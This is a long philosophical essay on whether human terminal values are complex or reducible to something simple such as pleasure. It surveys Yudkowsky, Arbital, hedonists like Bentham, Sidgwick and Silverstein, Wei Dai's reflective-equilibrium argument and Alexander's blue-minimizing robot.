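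Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had argued that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace actual discovery. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. When Stock replied that they would be far more fun than doing the science, Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

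If Yudkowsky valued discovery only for the joy it brings, he should have preferred a better source of joy. He still thinks joy matters. He finds that he would not value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. He concludes that full value requires both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it.

The essay also says that to reduce all value to happiness, someone would have to prove that happiness is the only consequence anyone cares about for its own sake. Showing that it plays a part in every decision, or even that it is always the most important consequence, wouldn't be enough, since a writer may take ibuprofen for a headache both to be rid of the pain and to get on with writing. One reader responded that whatever comes last in a chain of reasons should count as happiness by convention. That would make the reduction true by definition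 and therefore empty, like the claim that a mother who dies for her son must have preferred to do so.

Yudkowsky ends by saying that he has many terminal values, including art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship. The pill example supports only one of these. He gives separate cases for two others. He would be disturbed if people fell in love with mindless simulations, and he would care whether people had reached a happy future by their own efforts or a hidden puppet master had arranged it. In both cases he would mind even if the people involved never found out. This is good evidence that one thoughtful person values more than happiness, but much weaker evidence for a list as long as Frankena's.

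People have also proposed single values other than happiness. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky describes people who believe they have found the one simple goal that a superintelligent machine would need, such as maximizing complexity. When he asks what would happen to a mother's love for her children, the person proposing this goal replies that the machine would encourage it because the relationship is complex. Yudkowsky objects that this person stopped searching at a result they already liked, while a machine really trying to maximize complexity would go on to check whether anything else was more complex.

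He also points out that people who defend the principle recommend complexity because it leads to mothers loving their children, which suggests that love is what they value. Someone who valued only complexity would instead say that a mother's love matters because it adds to complexity, and that it would stop mattering if it became simpler. Asking why a defender recommends a value is a useful check on any single-value theory, because the answer can reveal a second value that the defender relies on.

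Another argument in the essay is less convincing. Yudkowsky calls it a known fact that people do not derive a parent's love for a child, or a man's love for a woman, from each other or from any other value, and he adds that a mother needs no moral philosophy to love her daughter. But people follow many instrumental habits without thinking about what they are for. A driver brakes for a truck without deriving the action from a wish to survive, and braking is still a means. The third-alternative test is better evidence because it checks whether the person would give up the thing if something else served its supposed purpose better.

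Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, apply the test to whole moral theories. They imagine an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles, and enforce them literally throughout the universe forever. A genie told to maximize pleasure would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. If told to minimize human suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people so that lying quietly on the ground satisfied them completely. Muehlhauser and Helm offer these cases as prompts for intuition, not as proof. The cases count against the theories tested, but a simple theory that nobody has thought of could still pass.

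### Independent facts and short summaries

Even if no entry on Frankena's list were a means to any other, the list might still have a short description. A table of the first thousand square numbers has a thousand entries, none of which is a means to another, but "multiply each number by itself" generates all of them. Arbital accordingly divides the thesis into several propositions. The first, *intrinsic complexity*, is that value consists of a large number of independent facts that no single simple rule generates. The second, *incompressibility*, is that attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail, as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce them to pleasure did, and that no simple instruction happens to produce outcomes of high value either. (The third, that value is fragile, is about what happens when part of a description is missing.)

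Arbital contrasts value with the search for truth. Natural selection equipped people to find fruit trees and recognize poisonous snakes, and their descendants worked out how the planets move. Arbital argues that they could do this because finding the truth has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Someone who has this core can apply it to questions that nobody had in mind before. On this view, value has no such core, so getting many moral questions right gives little assurance of getting a very different one right.

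The first half of incompressibility adds little to intrinsic complexity, since facts that no simple rule generates cannot be summarized by one. The second half, that no simple instruction will do, is a separate claim. Suppose a diner ranks a thousand dishes in an order with no pattern. Describing the ranking takes about 8,500 bits. But if boiled rice is at the top, "serve boiled rice" gives the diner what they want most, and picking one dish out of a thousand takes only ten bits. Complicated values can therefore have a simple best outcome, so showing that values are complicated is not enough to show that no simple instruction will do.

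### The counting argument

Arbital expects every attempt at a short summary of human values to fail, mainly because most strings have no short summary. If a description of human values is 1,000 bytes long, it is one of 2^8000 strings of that length, since a byte is eight bits. A program that saves at least ten bytes can be at most 990 bytes, or 7,920 bits, long. There are 2^7921 − 1 programs of that length or shorter, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^79, or about 6 × 10^23, can be shortened by ten bytes or more.

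Arbital's figure of "fewer than 1 in 1024" is true but sets much too high a limit on how many strings can be compressed. The calculation apparently treated ten bytes as ten bits, since 1,024 is 2^10. The correct figure makes the argument stronger, and the odds are far worse for a very short summary. Fewer than one 1,000-byte string in 2^7919, a number with 2,384 digits, has a program of ten bytes or less. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky similarly says that one should no more expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function than to compress a large computer file to ten bits. Ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 files.

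The counting argument applies to strings drawn at random, with every string equally likely. Most strings that people care about are not like that. A passage of 1,000 English characters, stored at one byte each, takes 1,000 bytes. If it uses only lowercase letters and spaces, five bits per character are enough, and the passage shrinks to 625 bytes plus a short decoding instruction. Almost no random 1,000-byte string can be shortened this much, but the passage can because it follows the habits of a language. Human values might follow some pattern too, as the energy levels of atomic nuclei turned out to do. Assuming that a description of human values is a typical string takes for granted that it has no pattern, which is the point in dispute.

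In a 2011 debate, one defender of the thesis argued for it without mentioning random strings. He said that there are many possible sets of values and only a few are simple. Humans would have one of those few only if something had built them cleanly around it, he argued, and brains are full of accidental detail. He called this an "antiprediction" because he was only declining to single out a rare possibility without evidence, not making a surprising claim about human values. He compared hoping for simple values to expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and form a regular grid.

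Wei Dai, on the other side, asked why anyone should assume that simplicity is rare, since much of what mathematicians study is simple. He also pointed out that much of the detail in a brain, such as exactly how easily someone becomes addicted to gambling, has nothing to do with the person's values. The defender replied that some of the detail must be relevant, since people make decisions with their brains, and that finding a simple summary of it would still be remarkable.

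The antiprediction correctly puts the burden of proof on anyone who names a particular simple value. It gives weaker support to the claim that values are complicated, because the likelihood of simple values depends on the process that produced them. Simple strings are rare among all strings, but human values were not drawn at random from all strings. Defenders of complexity therefore need to explain where human values came from, and they usually say that natural selection left people with many separate drives.

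Another participant held that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, applies to facts and not to values, since nobody is obliged to want simple things. But what people want is a fact about them, so the razor does apply to theories of what they want, as long as one applies it to the whole theory. A theory with a single terminal value also has to explain why people seem to have many and why some would refuse the pill. That explanation may add more complexity than the shorter list of values removes.

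### Many values and values that are hard to define

A description of someone's values can be long because they have many values or because a single value takes a long time to define. The two often go together, but they can come apart:

| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| One value | Getting out of the maze | Worthwhile happiness, if its defenders are right |
| Many values | A collector who wants, for its own sake, one coin from each year from 1900 to 1999 | Ten thousand pieces of music, each loved to a different degree |

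Arbital explains "worthwhile happiness" with an imaginary conversation between a person and an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards. After the person objects and explains further, the AI proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a human being in a simulated world. The person explains that beliefs should be true and that relationships should be with real people, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. At each stage the person has to add something that did not follow from the earlier answers. Arbital concludes that defining worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as writing a formal rule for recognizing pictures of cats.

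The comparison with cats also suggests a difficulty for the thesis. A formal definition of a cat is very long, but most of it is information about cats, and a listener who already has that information needs only a few words to understand what it means to love cats. The strongest version of the thesis would therefore be that the description stays long even for a listener who knows every fact about brains, pleasure and relationships, because that listener would have no other reason to draw the line between worthwhile and worthless happiness where it falls. The conversation illustrates this claim, but it was written to do so, and nobody has measured how many questions a well-informed listener would need to ask.

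Arbital says that Frankena's list would not fit on a page of computer code because it has more than one entry and because many of the entries seem to have no short definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones. The second reason matters much more. If each of the eighteen entries had a short definition and a fixed ten-bit weight, the weights would take up only 180 bits, which is less than 23 bytes.

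The way values combine could add much more complexity. Moore thought that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Eighteen goods, each either present or absent, can combine in 2^18, or 262,144, ways. If the scores for these combinations followed no pattern, a table listing them at ten bits each would take more than 2.6 million bits. Nobody has shown that human preferences are anywhere near that irregular, but even a complete list of values may be only a small part of a utility function.

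### Why goodness might feel simple

Defenders of the thesis also have an explanation for why people resist it. They say the brain assesses a situation through an elaborate process, but people are aware of roughly a single quantity, a sense of how good or bad the situation is. The difference between a happy marriage and a wire in the pleasure center is immediately obvious, so it seems easy to state. Someone might want to shout at a machine to produce normal happiness and not this weird kind, as though "normal" and "weird" were simple properties. According to Arbital, the boundary between them is much more complicated than it feels.

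If this is right, the ease with which people tell good outcomes from bad ones is not evidence that the rule they follow is short or that it is long. Warmth also feels like a single quantity, and temperature is one. The explanation removes a reason to think that values are simple, but the case that they are complex still depends on the third-alternative test and on the difficulty of defining things like worthwhile happiness.

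### Philosophical pluralism

Moral philosophers have long debated how many ultimate values there are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), monists hold that there is one, while pluralists hold that there are several, which do not reduce to one another or to any "supervalue". Ross, a pluralist about duties, thinks there are several basic duties, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it, and that they share no feature from which they could all be derived.

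Moore thinks that many different things are good, including knowledge, beauty, affection and certain pleasures, but that they are all good because they share one simple, indefinable property, goodness. The encyclopedia therefore classifies him as a monist at the foundation and a pluralist at the level of ordinary choices.

Some pluralists argue from the difficulty of moral choices. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams observe that a person can choose correctly and still reasonably regret the option they gave up, which would be odd if the better option contained more of the same thing. The monist Thomas Hurka replies that such regret is possible even if pleasure is the only value, because giving ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another leaves the second person with nothing. The encyclopedia concludes that choices are clearly complex but that it would be invalid to infer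 from this that values are plural. That inference is close to the failed one from complicated conduct, although Stocker and Williams start from the experience of choosing rather than the number of things people do.

Pluralism and the complexity thesis support each other in places, but neither implies the other, because pluralism is about the number of values and the complexity thesis is about how long a description of them must be. Pluralists disagree about how many fundamental values there are, and Blum places a "very modest pluralism", with only a few very general values, at one end of the range. If those few had short definitions, pluralism would be true and human values would still be simple. A monist could likewise hold that worthwhile happiness is the only value and that its definition is extremely long. Moore's goodness is a single property, but he thinks no definition captures it,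 so his theory provides no short rule for identifying the things that have it.

The two overlap most on what counts as a single value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a word such as "well-being" may be a convenient name for a group of things, including pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. A theory that recognizes only well-being would then be monist in name only. Ruth Chang argues that the simpler a monist's account of the good, the less likely it is to explain the complexities of actual choices, but that making the account more complex brings it closer to pluralism. Defenders of complex values make a similar complaint about "happiness".

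Moral pluralism and the complexity thesis also differ in subject matter. Moral pluralists ask what is good or right, while the complexity thesis covers everything people want for its own sake, moral or not. The LessWrong wiki allows that only some human values may be morally relevant and that these might form a manageable subset. If so, a person could live by a short moral code, such as a handful of duties like Ross's, and also love mountains, jokes and old friends in ways that no short description would capture.

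## The case that human terminal values are few or simple

A hedonist can agree that people love mountains, jokes and old friends and still hold that pleasure is the only thing valuable for its own sake. On this view, the items on Frankena's list are the main sources of pleasure, and human terminal values can be described much more briefly.

In 2011, Wei Dai suggested on LessWrong that much of what people take for human values may be habit and impulse, which they would drop if they thought about it long enough. The values that remained might be simple, although he did not claim to know what they were.

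### Pleasure as the only end

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, held in 1789 that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. He proposed judging an act by the pleasures and pains it produces: how intense, long, certain and near they are, whether they lead to more of the same kind, whether they come mixed with their opposite, and how many people they reach. Knowledge and freedom are not separate items on his list. Reading lessons, for example, may be dull, but they still count as good because reading leads to so many later pleasures. Bentham also thought that no kind of pleasure was worth more than another, so the children's game of push-pin was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure.

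Henry Sidgwick argues in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that knowledge, art and virtue all bring pleasure, and that common sense praises them roughly in proportion to how much. He admits that many educated people regard them as ends apart from any pleasure they bring. But he notes that people are most impressed by knowledge when it has proved fruitful. He also doubts that anyone would want more freedom if they were certain it would make nobody happier, and he thinks virtue is worth cultivating mainly because it tends to increase happiness.

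Sidgwick's claim about proportion is better evidence than a list of pleasant things, because it describes a pattern that hedonism predicts. But people also enjoy getting what they already want. A collector is delighted to find a rare coin because she wanted it, and the more she wanted it, the greater her delight. If people valued knowledge and freedom for their own sake, their pleasure in each would also rise and fall with how much they valued it.

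Hedonists have a more general reason for focusing on pleasure. Bramble argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that the right motivation for the theory is the "experience requirement", the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what that being's experience is like. The principle has wide appeal. Even Yudkowsky, who rejects hedonism, sees little value in beautiful pictures on a screen that nobody looks at.

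The experience requirement doesn't imply hedonism, though. Kraut (2024) sees no value in virtue that is never active and involves no conscious thoughts or feelings, and he makes the same objection to knowledge, love and accomplishment. He suggests that a life goes well through several kinds of experience: intellectual exploration, feelings of loving and being loved, and a sense of accomplishment.

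### How means could come to seem like ends

People say that they want knowledge or friendship for its own sake, and a hedonist has to explain why. Matthew Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, borrows a theory of how desires form from the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. Silverstein might first study philosophy because he enjoys it. Each enjoyable hour strengthens the desire, until he wants to study philosophy for its own sake and would carry on for a while even if the enjoyment stopped. Only repeated unpleasant experiences would wear the desire away. (John Stuart Mill gave a similar account of the love of money.)

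Silverstein combines this with what Sidgwick called the "fundamental paradox of Hedonism", that people who aim too single-mindedly at pleasure get less of it. An artist absorbed in a painting enjoys the work more than one who paints in order to enjoy it. Experience therefore discourages people from pursuing happiness directly and rewards them for pursuing things like friendship and autonomy, until they want those things more than they want happiness. A hedonist who accepts the theory should expect people to have many ends.

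Roger Crisp, another defender of hedonism, offers an evolutionary explanation of why people value accomplishment, which Fletcher (2007) reconstructs in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*. Our hunter-gatherer ancestors gave those who brought home more food a larger share of it, along with esteem and status. Crisp asks whether valuing accomplishment might be a kind of "collective bad faith" inherited from those unreflective customs. He similarly suggests that people may value authenticity because those who prize honesty and genuineness are harder to deceive and so understand the world better.

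An observer who infers complicated values from complicated conduct mistakes means for ends. Hedonists say that people make this mistake about themselves, and that they seem to have many ends because there are many ways to get pleasure or, in Crisp's version, to survive in a group. The maze walker example shows that one goal can produce many different moves. But the walker has a single goal by stipulation. The hedonist has to show that a real person has no other goals, and explaining how something serves pleasure does not show that.

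Suppose a man took up the cello to impress a neighbor. Forty years after she moved away, he still plays every evening with the windows shut. His wish to impress her explains why he started, but it would be wrong to conclude that he still plays for her sake. If playing also calms him before bed, that doesn't show that he plays only for the calm, since he may also want to play for its own sake.

### What hedonists concede

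Silverstein accepts that people want many things for their own sake. His hedonism is a theory of well-being, meaning what makes a life go well for the person living it, and he argues that wanting something for its own sake does not make it part of one's well-being. In his example, tobacco companies add a chemical that makes cigarettes overwhelmingly addictive, and nearly everyone comes to want only to smoke. They don't enjoy it, and they refuse a proven cure when someone offers it. Silverstein finds it hard to believe that smoking is good for these people, although they want it for its own sake.

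The example shows a difference between what people want and what is good for them. It doesn't shorten a description of what they want, because an accurate account of the smokers' terminal values would have to mention smoking. Likewise, an account of the student's terminal values would have to mention philosophy, which the student has come to love for itself. If the theory of conditioning is right, a simple process has produced people with many terminal values.

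Silverstein also suggests that people who refuse a life of artificial happiness may be responding to its lack of aesthetic value, or of "perfectionist" value, which a life has when it develops what is central to human nature. An artificially happy life might be ugly or unworthy of a human being and still go well for the person living it. Silverstein protects hedonism about well-being this way, but he concedes still more than in his previous argument because he supposes that people also care about things other than well-being.

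Fletcher has an example, adapted from W. D. Ross, in which people care about more than the amount of well-being. Two worlds contain equal numbers of vicious and virtuous people, with well-being divided as follows:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicious people | 100 | 110 |
| Virtuous people | 110 | 100 |

Both worlds contain 210 units of well-being. Crisp holds that every reason for action comes from well-being, and Fletcher reads this as giving no more reason to bring about one world than the other. Someone who prefers World 1 also values well-being going to those who deserve it, and would hold this second value even if well-being consisted entirely of pleasure.

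Silverstein also argues that the history of our desires is evidence for hedonism. If experiences of happiness formed all our desires, then all our desires point toward happiness, and he thinks the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself. But he says in a note that happiness need not be the only source of desire, and if some desires have another source, there is no universal pattern to explain. Even a universal pattern could have a different explanation. If pleasure is the signal that teaches a brain what to pursue, then everything the brain learns to pursue will have been accompanied by pleasure, whether or not pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

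### Whether the same explanation undermines pleasure

Fletcher's main objection to Crisp is that evolution explains why people value pleasure just as well as it explains why they value accomplishment. Early humans who felt pleasure and pain strongly would have had more reason to eat, mate and avoid injury. The pleasures of understanding would have led them to learn about their surroundings and each other. If an evolutionary origin casts doubt on the value of accomplishment, it seems to cast the same doubt on the value of pleasure. Crisp admits that the evolutionary story alone is not enough to debunk accomplishment. He also accepts that evolutionary explanations do not undermine some beliefs, such as those about mathematics. Fletcher thinks Crisp gives too little guidance on how to tell which beliefs they do undermine.

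A hedonist might answer that pleasure is different because people feel its goodness directly. People seem to perceive that their own pleasure is good and their own suffering bad, and Katz (2008) finds it hard to see how anyone could discredit this by tracing it to an emotional reaction. A critic can say that people who value accomplishment are projecting their feelings onto something outside them, but when people value pleasure, the feeling is the thing they are judging. This is a good reason to think pleasure would survive the debunking of other values. It would be the only value left if debunking removed all the others, but Crisp does not claim that his story can do that on its own.

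Crisp's later work is also cautious about what such arguments can show. In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* (2016), he replies to Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who use an evolutionary argument against Sidgwick's view that a person has reason to pursue their own good. He finds this egoist principle no more or less vulnerable to debunking than the principle of impartial benevolence. He also says that Sidgwick does not give utilitarianism an advantage over Ross's pluralism and that both remain viable.

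A debunking explanation might also change people's values. Railton suggests that someone who learns how other ends came to seem desirable may lose confidence that those ends are part of their own good. If the student of philosophy learned how his love of the subject arose and then stopped valuing it for itself, hedonism would describe his values on reflection more accurately than his original ones.

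### A robot with no goal

Dai's argument grew out of a series of posts by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who then wrote on LessWrong as Yvain. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a machine with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, scans the scene and measures the color of what it sees. If the amount of blue passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at the blue area and moves on. An observer would naturally say its goal is to rid the world of blue things.

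Alexander then puts it in a room where a gray projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room. Next he fits a color-inverting lens over the camera, so yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this and starts shooting yellow things. Adding a module with human-level intelligence would not change the robot's behavior as long as the original program still controlled the laser. The module could understand holograms perfectly and be horrified to find itself shooting at yellow objects.

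Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Its builders may have wanted to destroy something blue, but the robot has no such aim. One could try to keep the claim that it has a goal by revising that goal to "minimize whatever registers as blue in the current visual system, except in the case of holograms". He calls this overfitting, which means adding detail to a theory until it matches the observations without explaining them.

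The maze walker behaved in complicated ways but had a simple goal. The robot has no goal, so in the earlier bound on conduct the planner and the environment have to account for everything it does. An observer who insists on assigning it a goal will need a longer one after each new experiment. If some human behavior resembles the robot's, treating every human tendency as a value will make human values look more complicated than they are.

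In a later post, Alexander offers a way to tell an urge from a preference. He is on a diet and feels an urge to eat the cookie in front of him. If instead of the cookie there were a red button that would teleport one from the store into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. If a green button would remove the urge, he would press it without hesitation. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him an astronaut and avoid one that took away the wish, because without the wish he would not become an astronaut.

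Some tendencies are harder to classify. *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* (2011), the last post in the series, describes Bob, who says a homeless man should get ten years in prison for stealing $1,000. Later, having forgotten this answer, he gives a hedge fund manager five years for stealing $1,000,000. His answers are stable as long as he never compares them. Alexander imagines an equation that predicts them exactly, with terms for the criminal's wealth, how recently Bob has eaten and whether his team has been winning. Bob would be horrified by the equation and would have it surgically removed if he could, so Alexander is reluctant to call it Bob's preference. He proposes that the nearest thing to a preference is a tendency that has reached reflective equilibrium.

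### Wei Dai's argument

John Rawls proposed *reflective equilibrium* as a method for justifying moral views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts with considered judgments, made in circumstances suited to moral deliberation, and looks for general principles that could accommodate them. When a judgment conflicts with a principle, the person revises one or the other. Bob does this when he sees both sentences side by side and decides that he was prejudiced.

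Dai applied the idea to the complexity thesis, whose defenders explain how evolution gave people many separate drives. Dai accepted that people's apparent values are complex, but pointed out that these may not be their real values. If a person's real values are those they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, most of the apparent ones could be "mere behavior", which the person would discard after enough thought. Explaining how the drives evolved does not show which of them a person would keep. Dai therefore concluded that the usual argument fails to show that human values are complex, which is a weaker claim than saying that they are simple.

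A commenter asked Dai whether he would really give up boredom, sympathy for other conscious people, or the wish not to be controlled too strongly by an outside agent. Dai said he didn't know, but that it seemed plausible. He felt boredom and acted on it, but he sometimes wished he got bored less easily. When he asked himself why he might dislike a future in which everyone could enjoy the same thing over and over, he found an aversion to things that look too easy. The only source he could find for that aversion was a wish to signal that he liked a challenge, and he did not want to base his real preferences on that. He said the same was true of the other two values, and that after he had thought about them long enough, it became unclear why he would want to keep them.

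He then objected to the words "keep" and "discard". In his view, people have to create preferences out of intuitions, so they need a reason to add each value rather than a reason to remove it.

Dai's introspection about boredom is evidence about one person, just as Yudkowsky's refusal of the discovery pill was. Dai's demand for reasons is more doubtful. When people give a reason for wanting something, they usually name something else that it leads to or is part of. A terminal value has no such reason by definition. Requiring one would rule out pleasure along with boredom and sympathy, leaving the person with no terminal values. To reach a short list rather than an empty one, Dai has to let people accept some values without reasons, and he would have to explain why sympathy is not one of them.

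### What might survive reflection

One participant thought much of the complexity would survive reflection because many values are *self-defending*. A father who considered giving up his love for his daughter would foresee that he would protect her less, and would refuse because he loves her. Someone who wants varied experiences can refuse to give up that desire for the same kind of reason. The participant added that these values are not much more arbitrary than any version of hedonism precise enough to use, so they and hedonism are likely to be kept or rejected together.

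Another commenter replied that many beliefs also make people resist giving them up, and that this is little reason to hold them. Someone who believes that doubt is sinful will find that belief hard to question, even if it is false. The objection's strength depends on whether values are beliefs about an independent moral truth, as the commenter assumed. If they are, a value can be mistaken however firmly a person holds it. Otherwise, it is less clear what the father would be wrong about. Silverstein's smokers are an awkward case for anyone who relies on this resistance alone, because they refuse the cure and so would not press Alexander's green button.

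Reflection may also rank values without removing them. A commenter gave the example of reading funny websites when he could be writing a novel. He approves of reading the websites, but less than he approves of writing, and once he has done a good bit of work on the novel, he has no reservations about reading them. A person who gave up the lesser value in every such conflict would lose things they would have been glad to keep. Giving a value less weight also does not shorten the description of a person's values, since a small weight takes about as much space to write down as a large one.

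Bob's corrected rule could be fairer than the original but about as long. One reader suggested that people imagine the homeless man with a gun and the fund manager with a spreadsheet, and that violence makes a theft worse. If Bob realized on reflection that he had been thinking this way, he might still distinguish between the two crimes but state the difference more carefully.

In a further reply to Dai, a commenter argued that reflective equilibrium depends heavily on where a person starts. If the process allowed people to modify themselves, he said, he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Dai would begin by weakening his own. They could finish with very different values, so the commenter found this version of the idea almost useless. Dai agreed that their values could diverge, and said that this could happen through thinking alone if people began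 with different intuitions about how to settle conflicts. But he still found the idea useful for showing that nobody had an argument that everyone's real values are complex.

Others doubted that there is a single equilibrium. One said that if he had to construct one, he would stay as close as possible to the values he already endorsed, and since those are complex, the result would probably be complex too. Someone who gives more weight to theoretical neatness would construct a simpler one. People have to bring to the process an intuition about whether closeness or neatness matters more.

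Participants in the debate also used "reflective equilibrium" in two senses: a temporary agreement among a person's present judgments, which a new argument may upset, or a final state after the person has considered every argument. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the term as the end point of deliberation. People can report on a temporary equilibrium, as Dai did when he described his thoughts about boredom. Nobody has reached the final one, so confident claims about its contents, whether simple or complex, are predictions.

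### The unanswered questions inside utilitarianism

If reflection did lead someone to a simple theory, utilitarianism would be a likely candidate. "Maximize the balance of pleasure over pain" looks very short. One of Dai's critics answered that even this theory leaves several questions open, and that changing a single answer can lead to dramatically different preferences:

| Question | A case where the answer matters |
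|---|---|
| How many minds are there? | Two computers run exactly the same happy experience. This could count as one experience or two. |
| What counts as pleasure? | A simple program stores its reward as a number. Storing a number ten times larger might make it ten times more valuable, or make no difference. |
| How much mind does value require? | Someone gradually removes the memory and intelligence of a happy artificial mind. Its value might fade, stop suddenly or stay the same. |
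| How does pleasure add up across people? | Ten people have 8 units each, or a hundred people have 1 unit each. The total favors the hundred, by 100 to 80, and the average favors the ten, by 8 to 1. |
| What happens in an infinite world? | Infinitely many people have a good life, or infinitely many have a better one. Both totals are infinite, so the totals cannot rank them. |

Infinite worlds cause a further problem when they contain both pleasure and pain. Suppose that infinitely many happy people have a score of +1 and infinitely many unhappy people have −1. If we count them alternately, starting with a happy one, the running total stays between 0 and 1, but if we count two happy people for each unhappy one, it grows without limit. Either order eventually includes everyone, so the theory needs a rule for choosing the order, or a way to do without one.

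Fred Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* (1997), denies that there is a single feeling of pleasure, because people correctly apply the word to very different feelings. Crisp disagrees. According to a review of his book *Reasons and the Good*, he thinks the warmth of sunbathing and the cool sweetness of lemonade are two ways of being enjoyable, much as red and blue are two ways of being colored.

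*Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp, 2006) calls this kind of view internalism, because it treats enjoyment as having a special "feeling tone". If Crisp is right that enjoyment has this tone, a listener who knows the feeling may need only a few words to understand what hedonists value. Externalism defines enjoyment as any experience toward which a person takes a special attitude, such as desire. This definition can be just as short, but it identifies pleasures partly by what people want. Silverstein notes that if happiness and satisfied desire depend on each other in this way, the difference between hedonism and desire-based theories begins to fade.

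Dai took the complexity thesis to claim that human values are much more complex than those of an agent that only maximizes pleasure. He replied that the list of open questions didn't show this, because it made every theory of value complex. His critic reported being more confident that all values are complex than that human values are especially complex.

A precise statement of utilitarianism and a list of evolved ends can both be long, but for different reasons. A utilitarian has to specify how to identify pleasure and add it up, but does not have to extend that description when people discover a new kind of music. A list of things that people value for their own sake may have to grow with each such discovery. One commenter offered his taste in food as an example of complexity, since it depends on fat, salt, texture, temperature, the weather, his culture and what he has eaten that week.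 A hedonist can treat all of these as factors in what causes pleasure and leave the value itself unchanged. Someone who wanted those particular flavors for their own sake would need to include them in the description of their values.

A theory can also be short and still hard to find. Suppose utilitarianism had twenty open questions, each with four possible answers. 40 bits would be enough to specify one version to a reader who had the list of questions. But a person who was 90 percent likely to answer each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all twenty right only about 12 percent of the time. Dai's critic argued, without these numbers, that a little uncertainty about many such questions means probably going wrong. He added that utilitarians had made little progress toward a usable theory in sixty years. Dai answered that until recently they had had little reason to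 seek such precision, and that science might help identify pleasure and pain. He also wondered whether a person with no intuitions about a question could reasonably treat this as indifference rather than uncertainty, in which case any answer would do.

### Whether people can be wrong about having simple values

Dai thought that the original argument from evolution, if sound, would prove that anyone who claimed to have simple values was factually wrong about them. Without it, he said, defenders of complex values might have to retreat to saying that such a person's plans would be bad by the defenders' own values. The two would then disagree, but neither would have to be wrong about what they themselves value.

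The answer depends partly on what "values" means. If a person's terminal values are whatever they now want for its own sake, then a convinced hedonist who would refuse to trade a friend for a more entertaining one is probably wrong to think pleasure is their only terminal value. If terminal values are those the person would keep after reflection, the attachment to the friend may be a habit they would give up. One participant in the discussion of the robot said that on this view values would differ greatly from person to person, because philosophical intuitions vary more than primitive desires do, so some people's values would be simple and others' would not. He added that his own philosophical values gave a lot of weight to his primitive ones.

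People who prefer simple theories could still be mistaken about their reflective values, and they could detect some of these mistakes. A hedonist could study what hedonism recommends, including in the cases in the table above, and see whether they still accept it. If they keep making exceptions for friendship or desert, even after learning where those attachments came from, they have good evidence that their values are not as simple as they thought. They could also examine their liking for simple theories as Dai examined boredom. If that liking turned out to rest on a wish to seem rigorous, then by Dai's standard it would be no better a basis for their values than a wish to seem fond of challenges was for his.

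Suppose a hedonist passes all of these tests, while a friend who has thought just as long and knows just as much still loves ten thousand pieces of music for their own sake. The argument from evolution doesn't show that the hedonist is mistaken, and the argument from reflection doesn't show that the friend is. The claim that *human* terminal values are complex would then be true of the friend but false of the hedonist.

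## The case that means turn into ends

A person who loves ten thousand pieces of music learned to love them over time. They may have first heard some at dances, which they attended to meet people, and practiced others to please a teacher. If they later came to love those pieces for their own sake, some of their means turned into ends, and their list of terminal values grew longer. The maze walker's goal never changed, so that example doesn't show whether an agent that pursues a simple goal for long enough will come to value its means for their own sake.

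Some writers find a change of this kind in natural selection, over many generations. Others find it in learning, within a single life.

### Natural selection and the "shards of desire"

Biologists judge an inherited trait by its effect on *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes that reach later generations through its own and its relatives' offspring. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection, whose only criterion is fitness, did not produce people who care only about fitness. Such people would have sex only to conceive and would give up sweets as soon as they became harmful. People instead use contraception and eat cookies, and nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness.

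His main answer is that selection cannot redesign a brain. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. Early brains could not foresee that a child who eats fatty food now is more likely to survive the winter, so selection favored brains that found fatty food rewarding. The animal then only had to learn where to get more. Animals evolved similar rewards for building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings and having sex. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things that already rewarded them. An engineer might have replaced all the old rewards with a single goal and a library of facts about what serves it, but that would have been a far larger change.

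Yudkowsky adds that the earliest brains could use only short-term desires. Fitness is also hard to apply as a concept. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of human genes, but the relatedness that matters for fitness depends on the variation that relatives share within a population, and by that measure a sister is one-half related. An agent that tried to maximize fitness without knowing this kind of thing would do badly. Selection by a single criterion therefore left people with what he calls "a thousand shards of desire".

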